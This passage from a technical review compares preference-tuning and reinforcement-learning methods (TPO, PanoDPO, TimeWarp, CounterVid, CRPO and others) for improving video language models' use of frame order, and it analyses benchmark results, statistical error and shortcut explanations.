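RRPO is the clearest case of a hallucination gain without a matching temporal gain. After RRPO tuning, the model answered about 18 more of EventHallusion's 409 yes-or-no questions correctly, but its TVBench score didn't change. Of the three hallucination benchmarks, it improved only on EventHallusion, the one that doesn't link its questions in pairs. The gain could therefore come from a stricter threshold for answering yes, though the model may equally have become better at recognising unusual events. Comparing the share of yes answers before and after tuning would help to decide between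 these explanations.

TPO changed almost nothing here. However, Wu and colleagues gave every model 8 frames, and TPO is meant for long videos, where a model has many more frames to choose from. The result is therefore weak evidence about how TPO performs on long videos.

ArrowRL has the only sizeable gain on TVBench, at 2.7 points. On roughly 2,500 questions, that is about three standard errors if a fifth of the answers changed, so it is unlikely to be chance. ArrowRL also gained 8.5 points on VideoHallucer's temporal pairs but lost 2 points on MVBench, which models can largely answer without frame order. This pattern would be expected if training had shifted the model towards using order, and ArrowRL is the only method in the table that trains on reversed clips. But its scores fell slightly on TempCompass and on VidHalluc's order questions, and a model could also gain on TVBench by better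 recognising what the ordered frames show.

SEASON itself needs no training. Like the contrastive decoding that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues proposed with EventHallusion, it subtracts the model's predictions for an altered version of the video. When the altered version only added noise to the frames, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score on VidHalluc's order questions rose from 53.0% to 75.7%. A version designed to blur differences over time did only slightly better, at 77.7%. On VideoHallucer's temporal pairs, the noisy version didn't improve the score, which went from 52.5% to 52.0%. As with DINO-HEAL, most of the improvement on VidHalluc's order questions seems to come from something other than better understanding of order, which is a reason not to treat these questions as a measure of temporal grounding.

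### One frame after tuning

The most direct check would be to give the tuned model less of the video, but none of these comparisons does this. The main experiments in the LLaVA-Hound, LeanPO and VistaDPO papers do not test the tuned model with no video, one frame or shuffled frames, though VistaDPO's reversal test comes closest. Wu and colleagues shuffle frames only to build alternative inputs for their own method, and they score TPO, RRPO and ArrowRL on ordinary clips.

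In *POVQA*, Dahal, Ghimire and colleagues (2025) did run a one-frame test. Their method blends the frames of each second into one image and gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B up to 60 of these images, with the subtitles. They trained the model on questions about films, first by supervised fine-tuning and then, in some versions, by DPO. For the one-frame test, they used the frame at which an annotator had paused the film to ask the question, so the frame was very well chosen. The scores below measure word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1.

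| Input | Before tuning | Best after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One key frame | 0.070 | 0.563 |
| Up to 60 blended images | 0.212 | 0.550 |

The longer input tripled the score before tuning, but after tuning one frame did as well as the whole sequence. The gain on this measure therefore doesn't depend on having more than one frame, and much of it probably comes from learning to write short answers in the style of the references. With the full input, the best score was 0.550 after supervised fine-tuning alone and 0.543 after DPO, so DPO didn't improve it. Dahal and colleagues report a difference of −0.005 between the DPO models with the full input and the one-frame models, but the difference in their tables is −0.020.

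The full input still has an advantage on measures of meaning. The best score for similarity between the model's explanations and the reference explanations was 0.597 with the full input and 0.564 with one frame. The advantage is small, and it comes from single runs on part of a dataset with only 239 questions.

TVQA is a much larger set of questions about television episodes. The untuned model scored 69.7% on it with the blended images and 56.8% with one key frame, so the extra images clearly help on these questions. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the model scored 64.7% with the blended images. This 5-point drop is a real loss of accuracy, since the margin of error on the sample of 5,000 questions is about 1.4 points.

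## Preference tuning with shuffled or counterfactual videos

Two ordinary answers to the same clip can differ in length, style or the objects they name, and DPO rewards a model for using whichever difference is easiest. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 try to build preference pairs in which the difference concerns time. TPO and TimeWarp do this through the answers, while PanoDPO and CounterVid also change the video.

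### TPO: answers from the wrong part of a video

Li and colleagues designed TPO for long videos, where a model often fails because it overlooks the relevant part. They make each pair in five steps:

1. They pick a segment of a video, and an image model captions each of its frames.
2. GPT-4o-mini reads the captions and writes questions about the segment.
3. The model that they are going to tune answers each question from the segment's frames. This is the preferred answer.
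4. The same model answers again, either from frames elsewhere in the video or from only some of the segment's frames. This is the rejected answer.
5. GPT-4o-mini removes pairs in which the question is unclear, the preferred answer is wrong or the rejected answer is better.

The training adds a second term to the DPO loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(r^+\mid V,q)\right]$$

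This term directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, which counteracts DPO's tendency to lower the probabilities of both answers. Its weight α was 0.5 for LongVA-7B, an open model for long videos, and 1 for LLaVA-Video-7B. Each model trained on about 10,000 pairs. The table gives LongVA's accuracy in percent.

| Training | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 58.8 | 52.6 |
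| Supervised, on the preferred answers | 52.7 | 58.9 | 53.9 |
| Supervised, on answers by GPT-4o-mini | 53.1 | 59.9 | 54.2 |
| LLaVA-Hound's method, same videos | 52.6 | 59.3 | 53.7 |
| TPO | 54.2 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

TPO beats the best alternative by 0.9 to 1.8 points. The MLVU gain depends on mixing the two kinds of rejected answer equally. With only one kind, the MLVU score stayed at about 58.6%, no better than before tuning.

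None of these benchmarks tests order well. VBenchComp classified fewer than 18% of the questions in each as Temporal. TPO's pairs don't require order either, since frames from elsewhere in a video usually show different things. Two further experiments suggest that LongVA became better at finding relevant frames after tuning. Untuned LongVA did worse on MLVU with 128 frames than with 64, while the tuned version kept improving. The tuned version was also better at answering questions about a single image hidden in a three-hour video, which requires finding and understanding only that frame.

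The main TPO results don't include any hallucination benchmarks. In the SEASON comparison, which gave every model only 8 frames, TPO hardly changed the scores on three hallucination benchmarks.

### PanoDPO: damaged videos as the rejected input

Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Temporal Inconsistency*, add two comparisons to ordinary DPO. Write ρ(r | V, q) for the logarithm of π_θ(r | V, q) / π_ref(r | V, q), the ratio from the DPO formula. The PanoDPO loss for one example is then the sum of three terms:

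$$\begin{aligned} &-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(r^+\mid V,q)-\rho(r^-\mid V,q)]\big)\\ &-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(r^+\mid V,q)-\rho(r^+\mid V^-,q)]\big)\\ &-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(r^+\mid V,q^-)-\rho(r^+\mid V,q)]\big) \end{aligned}$$

The first term is ordinary DPO. The second trains the model to give the right answer a higher probability with the intact video than with V⁻, a copy whose frames are shuffled, cropped or partly replaced by blanks. In the third, q⁻ is the question with misleading text added. As printed, this term rewards the model for keeping the right answer despite the misleading text. The paper's prose calls q⁻ the rejected question, but treating it that way in training would teach the opposite, so the formula is probably the more accurate description. The videos, questions and answers come from LLaVA-Hound's preference data.

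Liang and colleagues test the result on TemRobBench, their set of 1,686 questions about instructional videos. In one part, they swap events in the video and ask what order is shown. The correct option is the new order, one wrong option is the original order, and the other two are wrong for both versions. GPT-4o answered correctly for 67.1% of the original videos and 16.8% of the edited ones, similar to its results on Ahn and colleagues' rearranged videos.

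The next table covers this part of the benchmark. "Consistently right" means correct in at least three of four runs with the options in different positions. "Switched" is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong on the edited video because the model still gave the original order.

| Model and training | Consistently right | Switched |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, supervised only | 8.8% | 72.2% |
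| with ordinary DPO | 9.6% | 69.4% |
| with PanoDPO | 16.6% | 55.5% |
| LLaVA-Hound-7B, supervised only | 0.7% | 60.3% |
| with ordinary DPO | 0.9% | 61.2% |
| with PanoDPO | 8.9% | 56.4% |

PanoDPO clearly does better than ordinary DPO here, but the tuned models may not be identifying the new order. The second term of the loss trains a model to give its original answer a lower probability when the frames are out of order. A model that learns only to avoid the original order and guesses among the other three options will be consistently right on 11% of the questions if it guesses independently each time, and on 33% if it always repeats the same guess. A score of 16.6% is compatible with this strategy.

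PanoDPO also raised LLaVA-OneVision's scores on Video-MME (from 58.2% to 60.9%), LongVideoBench (from 55.6% to 58.9%) and ActivityNet-QA (from 56.6% to 59.8%). Frame order matters little on the first two benchmarks, and on ActivityNet-QA a model trained on single frames once beat the best multi-frame models. Much of PanoDPO's effect is therefore probably a more general reliance on the video.

Shuffling makes a clip worse evidence only if the question depends on order. If the question about the kitchen clip is "Are there two pots on the stove?", the answer is still yes after shuffling, and training the model to doubt it is a mistake. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this a false rejection in *PaMi-VDPO*. They tuned LLaVA-OneVision-7B with shuffled clips as the rejected input, once on 3,000 questions that GPT-4o had identified as temporal and once on 3,000 random questions. Tuning on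 the temporal questions reduced hallucination and preserved general accuracy, while tuning on the random ones was unstable and lowered it.

Ding and colleagues avoid most false rejections by altering each clip in several ways and giving the most weight in training to the altered clip that most changes the model's output for that question. This raised the model's VideoHallucer score by 5.3 points. PanoDPO has no such safeguard, and LLaVA-Hound's questions were not selected to depend on frame order, so many of PanoDPO's shuffled clips are probably false rejections.

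### TimeWarp: answers to a rearranged story

In *Harnessing Synthetic Preference Data for Enhancing Temporal Understanding of Video-LLMs*, Vani, Jena and colleagues (2025) introduce TimeWarp, a method that builds pairs of answers based on different orderings of the same events. They start from a public collection of videos with a caption for each scene, and cut the videos to at most 105 seconds, with at least two scenes in each. GPT-4o-mini reads the captions in order and writes questions and answers about what comes first, last, before or after. It then answers the same questions from captions in shuffled or reversed order. Training uses ordinary DPO, with the first answer as the preferred one and the second as the rejected one.

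A pair like this can require a model to use frame order. But the DPO pairs seem to use only the original videos, so the preferred answer always follows the usual order of events in real videos. In the paper's example, the preferred answer puts a title card at the beginning, and the rejected answer puts it after some other images. A model can learn from text alone that videos open with title cards. The rejected answer is also about twice as long.

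If training also included the rearranged videos with the preferences swapped, a model would gain no advantage from knowing the usual order. Vani and colleagues tried this only in a side experiment with KTO, a tuning method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. LLaVA-Hound then scored 53.5% on TempCompass's multiple-choice questions, compared with 56.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 61.3% after TimeWarp with DPO. The KTO training was unstable, so the result is weak evidence about the value of the swapped pairs.

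For the main experiments, they combined about 15,000 TimeWarp pairs with LLaVA-Hound's 17,000. They also tried a variant, TimeWarp-Implicit, whose rejected answers come from the model when it is told to invent events or given frames with reduced resolution or colour. A "combined" run used a mixture of all the data. The table gives accuracy in percent, including results on TimeWar, a multiple-choice benchmark they made in much the same way as the training data.

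| Model and training | TVBench | TempCompass | TimeWar, original | TimeWar, rearranged | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Hound, supervised | 45.2 | 56.5 | 49.7 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-Hound, ordinary DPO | 44.0 | 57.0 | 49.9 | 49.7 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-Hound, combined | 42.0 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-Hound, TimeWarp-Implicit | 40.2 | 55.7 | 61.0 | 60.2 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-Hound, TimeWarp | 47.4 | 61.3 | 55.4 | 55.1 | 0.2 |
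| Video-LLaMA3, supervised | 43.6 | 63.9 | 53.9 | 51.4 | 2.5 |
| Video-LLaMA3, ordinary DPO | 43.6 | 64.0 | 55.0 | 52.7 | 2.4 |
| Video-LLaMA3, combined | 42.8 | 65.8 | 55.9 | 51.8 | 4.1 |
| Video-LLaMA3, TimeWarp-Implicit | 43.1 | 64.6 | 54.7 | 51.4 | 3.3 |
| Video-LLaMA3, TimeWarp | 43.5 | 65.6 | 56.4 | 52.9 | 3.6 |

### Two readings of a small drop

Vani and colleagues report that rearranging the scenes lowers Video-LLaMA3's score by about 3 points and LLaVA-Hound's by only about 0.5. They conclude that their tuning makes models more robust. Each figure matches the average drop across that model's five rows in the table, including the baselines. Both models were therefore tuned in every row. The table has no values from before tuning, so the two figures compare different models rather than the same model before and after tuning.

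Comparing rows for the same model doesn't support the conclusion either. LLaVA-Hound's drop is the same after TimeWarp as after ordinary DPO, and Video-LLaMA3's is larger after TimeWarp than after either baseline. Almost all the TimeWarp scores are multiples of 0.02, which suggests 5,000 questions per version and a standard error of about 0.7 points for each score. With that much error, LLaVA-Hound's drops are too small to distinguish from zero, and the differences between Video-LLaMA3's rows could also be noise.

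If the drop were an order gain, a small drop would instead mean that the order of the scenes hardly affects the score, which is a weakness in a model that is supposed to follow events. Vani and colleagues come close to this view when they attribute the larger drops of newer models to better temporal reasoning.

Which reading is right depends first on the answer key for the rearranged videos.

| Key for the rearranged video | Model that follows the order shown | Model that ignores order |
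|---|---|---|
| Original answers | large drop | no drop |
| New answers | no drop | a drop if it relies on the usual order, otherwise little or none |

The paper's method diagram shows GPT-4o-mini choosing the correct option from the rearranged captions, so the answer key was probably new. If so, the drop is not an order gain, and a model that follows events should indeed show a small drop. But a model that ignores order and relies on cues that rearranging doesn't affect can also show a small drop.

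Questions whose correct answer changes between the two versions of a video can distinguish the two cases. A model that ignores order gives the same answer to both versions, so it can be right on only one of them. If every answer changed, its average over the two versions could not exceed 50%. LLaVA-Hound averages 55% after TimeWarp, but a model that ignores order could reach that if about a tenth of the answers stayed the same. To settle this, Vani and colleagues would need to publish the answer key, the share of answers that change, and paired accuracy on the questions whose answers change.

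The paper's other results make it more likely that LLaVA-Hound mostly uses cues unrelated to order. TimeWarp-Implicit doesn't rearrange anything, yet it raised the model's TimeWar score by 11 points on both versions, twice as much as TimeWarp did, while the model's TVBench score fell by 5 points. TimeWar must therefore measure much besides order.

Another test compared both models before and after tuning on 500 videos, each with four yes-or-no statements about the order of two events, two true and two false. Both models judged all four correctly less than 1% of the time. A model that picked an order at random and answered consistently would do so 50% of the time. When three correct judgements were enough, TimeWarp improved LLaVA-Hound's results by 2 to 3 points and slightly lowered most of Video-LLaMA3's. These results give no sign that either model reliably keeps track of order.

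### CounterVid: generated alternatives

Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *CounterVid*, object that shuffling frames seldom produces a video of a different, plausible event. They generate such videos instead:

1. Claude looks at one frame of a real clip and proposes several actions that could follow from it.
2. For each action, an image editor draws how the scene would look at the end. Claude checks the picture and asks for corrections, up to a limit of five attempts.
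3. A video generator produces a three-second clip that leads from the original frame to the end picture.
4. For questions about order, software joins several of these clips. The counterfactual video contains the same clips in another order.

The training method MixDPO uses the loss L_answers + λL_videos, with λ set to 1. The first term is ordinary DPO on a correct and an incorrect answer about the same video. The second keeps the question and answer fixed and compares the right video with the counterfactual one. The dataset has 26,167 pairs, half about single actions and half about order, and 70% contrast two videos.

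The video pairs about order rule out shortcuts unusually well. Both videos in a pair are made by joining clips, so neither looks stranger than the other, and the order is random, so knowing how events usually unfold doesn't help. All the clips start from the same frame, so the first frame of the joined video doesn't show which action comes first. The pairs about single actions are easier because one late frame can show the result. Ten people checked 300 examples from the held-out test set and judged 88% of the labels correct, but only 81% for questions that ask for a list of actions in order.

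The next table gives accuracy in percent. The second column is the list-in-order task from CounterVid's own test set.

| Model and training | Own test, order list | VidHalluc, order | EventHallusion | VideoHallucer | TempCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 16.5 | 82.7 | 70.1 | 54.1 | 73.2 |
| DPO on answers only | 37.1 | 87.8 | 72.7 | 55.1 | 73.4 |
| MixDPO | 43.8 | 90.5 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 73.7 |
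| InternVL3-9B, untuned | 13.2 | 39.3 | 64.6 | 54.6 | 69.3 |
| DPO on answers only | 56.4 | 83.5 | 73.5 | 59.5 | 70.3 |
| MixDPO | 61.3 | 88.8 | 73.7 | 58.9 | 70.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the answer pairs, which account for 44 of the 50 points that InternVL3 gained on VidHalluc's order questions. The untuned model scored below chance, probably because it often named only one action, and practice at listing actions could fix that. Adding the video pairs raised InternVL3's score by another 5 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 3, or about 32 and 16 questions out of 600. InternVL3's gain from the video pairs is fairly secure, but Qwen2.5-VL's is less certain.

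MixDPO raised each model's score by less than a point on TempCompass, which uses reversed and rejoined clips to make frame order matter. On that benchmark's separate caption-matching task, Qwen2.5-VL gained 4 points and InternVL3 lost 7. The large gains on CounterVid's own test therefore carry over only partly to real videos. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that models may use flaws in the generated clips as shortcuts, but consider this unlikely to explain all of the gains, since scores also rose on other benchmarks.

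After tuning with a version of PaMi-VDPO that used shuffled and cropped copies of the clips, Qwen2.5-VL scored 13.4% on the order list, slightly worse than before tuning. This result doesn't compare shuffled and generated clips on equal terms, because MixDPO also uses answer pairs and PaMi-VDPO did not. A fairer test would combine shuffled clips with MixDPO's answer pairs.

### Shuffling as both training signal and test

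Training with shuffled clips as rejected inputs changes what the shuffled-frame test measures, because a model can lower the second PanoDPO term just by making the right answer less likely on the shuffled clip, without changing its answers to the intact clip.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark with the full video both before and after such training, while its accuracy on shuffled clips falls from 57% to 51%. Its order gain, the difference between the two accuracies, has risen from 3 to 9 points, but it is no more accurate on real video. It may only have learned to avoid its first choice whenever a clip looks disjointed, a habit that false rejections encourage.

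A fall in shuffled accuracy can also be a good sign. When asked which lid comes first, a model that used to guess the usual order should drop to chance if the frames are shuffled. Questions that need several frames in any order, such as "Does the man open both pots?", can help separate the two explanations. If shuffled accuracy falls on these questions too, the model has learned to treat shuffled clips in general as unreliable.

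Before these methods, *Time Is MattEr* (2022) trained video classifiers with losses for recovering frame order and reducing reliance on static scenes. It then used the gap between their accuracy on original and shuffled videos to measure how well they avoided spatial bias.

None of the four preference-tuning papers uses an increase in order gain as its main evidence. The rearranged videos in PanoDPO and CounterVid have new answer keys. But TimeWarp and CounterVid both test on data from the same process that produced their training pairs, so a model can score higher on those tests by learning patterns in the output of GPT-4o-mini or the video generator.

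### Tests that the training has not touched

Fully reversed clips with their own correct answers are a better test for a model trained on shuffled clips. If the model has only learned to reject the original answer when a video looks unnatural, that won't lead it to the correct answer for the reversed clip. The reversal conflict could also show whether tuning changed how much the model relies on position codes. If the training included reversed clips, matched pairs of natural videos are safer, because neither video is altered and the model can't benefit from detecting unnatural input.

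In *TEMPLE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2-VL-7B describe videos from captions of their clips, then again with the captions dropped, shuffled or reversed. They used the second descriptions as the rejected answers for DPO, which they ran before supervised fine-tuning. They tested the models on Vinoground, which pairs two short videos with two captions that describe similar content in a different order. The text score requires the right caption for each video, and the video score requires the right video for each caption. Guessing gives 25% on both.

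| Model and training | Text score | Video score | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untuned | 34.0 | 26.6 | 60.4 |
| supervised only | 34.6 | 26.6 | 60.7 |
| TEMPLE | 37.2 | 29.6 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 41.6 | 34.6 | 63.1 |
| supervised only | 42.8 | 28.8 | 63.1 |
| TEMPLE | 44.2 | 25.8 | 63.8 |

Qwen2-VL improved by about 3 points on both the text and video scores of Vinoground. Qwen2.5-VL, which trained on the pairs that Qwen2-VL had generated, also improved on Video-MME and on the text score. But its video score fell by almost 9 points, to about the level of guessing, a loss that the other two scores didn't reveal. Most of that loss occurred in the supervised stage, and DPO didn't prevent it.

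### Evidence that temporal pairs help

LLaVA-Hound scored 3.4 points higher after TimeWarp than after ordinary DPO on TVBench, one of the benchmarks better protected against single-frame and static-scene shortcuts. TimeWarp used nearly twice as many pairs as DPO, but so did TimeWarp-Implicit, which left the model 7 points lower, so the content of the TimeWarp pairs must have mattered. Learning to reject shuffled videos can't explain the gain, because TVBench's clips are unaltered. However, Video-LLaMA3 gained nothing on TVBench and less than 2 points on TempCompass.

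For PanoDPO, Liang and colleagues compared the three ways of damaging a video. When the rejected clips in training were shuffled, LLaVA-OneVision was consistently right on 16.6% of the rearranged videos, compared with 14.3% when they were partly blank, 13.7% when they were cropped, and 12.4% when the training had no video term. The type of damage made almost no difference on questions with misleading text, so the advantage of shuffling is specific to order. But that advantage is only a few points on roughly 1,000 questions, and the model could have gained it by avoiding the original order.

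Poppi and colleagues varied the share of pairs that contrast two videos while keeping the total number of pairs fixed. Raising that share from 50% to 90% improved average accuracy on CounterVid's order questions by 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.1 points for InternVL3. Accuracy on single actions fell by half a point or less. These differences are modest and come from the group's own test set, but they appear where the method would be expected to produce them.

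Ding and colleagues found the opposite ranking on VideoHallucer. The score rose by 3.5 points when the rejected input was another clip from the same long video, but by only 1 point when it was a reversed clip. Another clip usually shows different objects and actions, and most VideoHallucer questions are about those. The rejected input that most improves a hallucination score may therefore teach a model little about the order of events.

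## Controlled tests before and after training

Most tuning results so far compare scores on ordinary clips before and after tuning. Papers that also test altered clips often do so only before or only after tuning. TimeWarp, for example, reports scores on rearranged videos only after tuning. To tell whether tuning improved a model's use of time, researchers have to ask it the same questions with every type of input, both before and after tuning.

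### Eight scores for one set of questions

Four inputs and two versions of the model give eight scores. Everything else has to stay fixed, including the sampled frames, the random order used for shuffling, the prompt and the program that reads the answers. The main result is

change in order gain = (full after − shuffled after) − (full before − shuffled before)

This equals the improvement with the full video minus the improvement with shuffled frames. Suppose a model scores 60% with the full video, 57% with shuffled frames and 42% blind before tuning, and tuning has one of two effects.

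| | Full video | Shuffled | Blind | Order gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 57% | 42% | 3 |
| After, if all three rise | 66% | 63% | 48% | 3 |
| After, if only the full-video score rises | 66% | 57% | 42% | 9 |

A leaderboard would show the same six-point improvement in both cases. If all three scores rise by six points, the order gain doesn't change, and the model may only have learned which answers tend to be right. The gains with and without the video could still come from different questions, so it's worth checking whether the model newly gets the same questions right in both conditions.

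If only the full-video score rises, the order gain grows by six points. Shuffled accuracy hasn't fallen, so the model has not just learned to treat shuffled clips as unreliable. Better object recognition could still produce this result on questions that also require order, as with the model that confused red lids with blue ones. Static questions about the same clips, such as what colour the lids are, would help rule that out.

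### How many questions this takes

For one version of the model, each question counts as +1 if the answer is right only with ordered frames, −1 if it is right only with shuffled frames, and 0 otherwise. The order gain g is the average of these values. If a share d of the n questions changes between right and wrong, the standard error of the order gain is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d-g^2}{n}}$$

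With 1,000 questions, a fifth of them changing, and a small order gain, the standard error is √(0.2/1000), or about 1.4 points. A change in order gain is the difference between two order gains. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the change is √2 times as large, or about 2 points. The next table gives standard errors for other test sizes under the same assumptions.

| Questions | A set of this size | SE of one order gain | SE of a change | Two standard errors |
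|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | Sadhu and Cooper's main test | 4.4 | 6.2 | 12.3 |
| 409 | EventHallusion, yes-or-no | 2.2 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 600 | VidHalluc, order of actions | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,580 | TempCompass, multiple choice | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 2,525 | TVBench | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Many tuning gains on TempCompass and TVBench are smaller than the thresholds in the last column. Even a real change of exactly two standard errors would pass that threshold only about half the time. A test needs about 2,000 questions to detect a real 4-point change 80% of the time.

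The independence assumption can make the estimated error too large or too small. The two versions of a model answer the same questions and tend to agree, so the true error is usually smaller than the estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends computing differences between models question by question. Related items make the true error larger. *evalci* (2026) notes that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated answers to the same item, and several questions about one clip raise a similar problem. The share of answers that change may also be well above a fifth on a benchmark where order matters a lot.

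### A test with checkable answers

Sadhu and Cooper ran most of this design, leaving out the single frame. Their study does not involve preference tuning. They used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers against a key. The specific method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model write several answers to each question, eight in this study. It then gives each answer the weight

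$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

where R_i is the reward for answer i and the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Training makes answers with a positive weight more likely and the others less likely.

Sadhu and Cooper trained four open models on questions about CLEVRER, a collection of computer-generated clips of colliding objects. The original test had 300 questions about what would have happened under different circumstances, but only 105 of them had exactly one correct option. They selected these 105 questions afterwards for the main analysis. The questions come from 86 videos, and random guessing would average 25% accuracy.

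| Model | | Ordered | Shuffled | Blind | Order gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | before | 37.1% | 40.0% | 17.1% | −2.9 |
| | after | 41.9% | 42.9% | 27.6% | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | before | 16.2% | 20.0% | 4.8% | −3.8 |
| | after | 35.2% | 22.9% | 24.8% | +12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | before | 66.7% | 67.6% | 16.2% | −1.0 |
| | after | 63.8% | 66.7% | 31.4% | −2.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | before | 7.6% | 10.5% | 18.1% | −2.9 |
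| | after | 30.5% | 30.5% | 23.8% | 0.0 |

The 8B model improved by 4.8 points with the ordered video (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 15.1), a gain of five questions that could be chance. It improved by 10.5 points, or eleven questions, with no visual input (0.9 to 20.6), but this doesn't mean that it learned to guess well. Without the video, all four models scored below chance before training and close to chance afterward, so they may just have learned to pick an option. The run records don't include the number of answers the scoring program couldn't read, so this explanation can't be checked.

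Refusals can greatly lower a model's blind baseline. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Video-MME reported a score of less than 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro without the video. With a prompt that told the model not to refuse, it scored 41.4%. Tests before and after training should both use such a prompt.

The 4B model's result is harder to attribute to answer format, because learning to pick an option should help with both ordered and shuffled frames. Its accuracy rose by 19 points with ordered frames but only 3 with shuffled ones. Its order gain rose by 16.2 points (interval 2.9 to 29.2), and the interval is about as wide as expected from the sample-size table.

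There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Sadhu and Cooper computed 41 order gains across their models, training recipes and test sets. Only three have intervals that exclude zero, and about two would do so by chance even if order never made a difference. Another recipe, which used puzzles made from unlabelled real videos, raised the same 4B model to 50.5% with ordered frames and 49.5% with shuffled ones. The order gain was only 1 point even though some of the puzzles required the model to put shuffled groups of frames back in order. Half of the test questions are evidently answerable without the order, which limits what the test can detect.

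In a second experiment, Sadhu and Cooper compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-VL-8B, using three training runs for each method and a new set of CLEVRER questions. Accuracy with ordered frames was 60.7% before training, 71.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 67.4% after GRPO. The order gain was 2.8 points lower with GRPO than with supervised fine-tuning, but the interval includes zero (−6.6 to 0.9). The standard deviation of that difference across runs was 1.6 points. Most papers on preference tuning seem to report a single run, and adding test questions does not reduce the error from variation between runs.

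Synthetic training also lowered scores on other benchmarks. After the first experiment's CLEVRER training, the 8B model fell from 70.7% to 44.0% on temporal questions from NExT-QA and from 62.1% to 36.9% on part of MVBench. Adding real-video questions to the training kept the scores at 69.7% and 59.8%. Answer format may again explain some of this kind of loss. In the second experiment, GRPO was 7.9 points behind supervised fine-tuning on NExT-QA, but the gap disappeared on questions where the program could parse both models' answers.

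The numbers are weak evidence about DPO, which uses a different training signal. The protocol can be applied to DPO unchanged, because it needs only the model's answers. The reason for using it also applies, since neither the checker nor the DPO loss depends on how the model distinguishes a good answer from a bad one.

### DyBench and answers that should change

*Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests one model with all four inputs before and after training. Its benchmark, DyBench, has 1,507 pairs of videos. The two videos in a pair show the same scene and come with the same question but have different correct answers. Some pairs are a clip and its reversal, some are a clip and its mirror image, and some are the same two events joined in opposite orders.

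Their training method, CRPO (counterfactual relational policy optimization), extends GRPO as follows:

1. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that doesn't see the video, reads each training question with its answer and decides whether reversing or mirroring the clip would change the answer.
2. Software makes the reversed or mirrored clip.
3. The model that is being trained writes eight answers for each version. For the original clip, it earns a reward for the correct answer.
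4. For the altered clip, it earns a reward for any answer other than the original one if the answer should change, and for the original answer if it should not.
5. Correct answers to the original clip earn a bonus in proportion to how often the model responds as intended to the altered clip, and the other way round.

The method therefore doesn't require the correct answer for the altered clip. During training, multiple-choice questions include an extra option, "None of the above", because the new answer may not be among the original options. About 20% of the video training questions are static, so a model that changed its answer for every reversed clip would lose reward on those.

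The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B in percent.

| Input | Single videos, before | Single videos, after | Pairs, before | Pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full video | 68.2 | 72.5 | 50.4 | 58.1 |
| One random frame | 35.1 | 37.9 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Shuffled frames | 42.3 | 44.3 | 10.2 | 13.2 |
| Text only | 27.7 | 36.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Chance | 35.1 | 35.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Du and colleagues use these figures to show that DyBench resists shortcuts, and it mostly does. As on TimeBlind, the paired scores without the video fall far below chance because the 13.3% chance level assumes a separate guess for each of the two videos.

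The untuned model was given the same tests. From before training to after, the order gain rose from 40.2 to 44.9 points in paired accuracy and from 25.9 to 28.2 points in single-video accuracy. If results with ordered and shuffled frames are unrelated, the standard errors of these changes are about 2.2 and 1.7 points, so the 4.7-point increase is about two standard errors and the 2.3-point increase is between one and two. This is some evidence that the model uses order better after training, and it is more direct than anything in the preference-tuning papers, but it isn't conclusive. When frames were shuffled, the model kept 22% of its above-chance single-video accuracy before training and 25% after, so its relative dependence on order did not increase.

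The text-only score on single videos rose by 9 points, twice as much as the full-video score did. As in the CLEVRER test, the text-only score started below chance and ended close to chance.

As with PanoDPO, the model could earn the reward for altered clips by simply avoiding its original answer, which leaves only the correct one when a question has two options. The scores are compatible with the model doing this to some extent. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points on DyBench's original videos and by about 5.9 points on the altered ones (calculated by subtraction). Compared with ordinary GRPO on the same data, CRPO's paired accuracy was 9.7 points higher on reversible actions, where the test uses the same reversal as the training. It was also 4.2 points higher on joined events, although CRPO never trained on rearranged segments, and 2.2 points higher on direction of movement.

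The gain on joined events is better evidence of general improvement. CRPO also raised the model's instance accuracy on TimeBlind from 27.8% to 36.0%, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 30.5%. Extra computation doesn't explain CRPO's advantage. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, doubling the number of answers in ordinary GRPO raised paired accuracy on DyBench from 48.2% to 50.2%, while CRPO reached 54.8%.

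Du and colleagues included TVBench in the training data, so it is no longer an independent test of these models. Their MVBench scores are also a little suspect, since most TVBench tasks come from MVBench.

### Shuffled frames as a control during training

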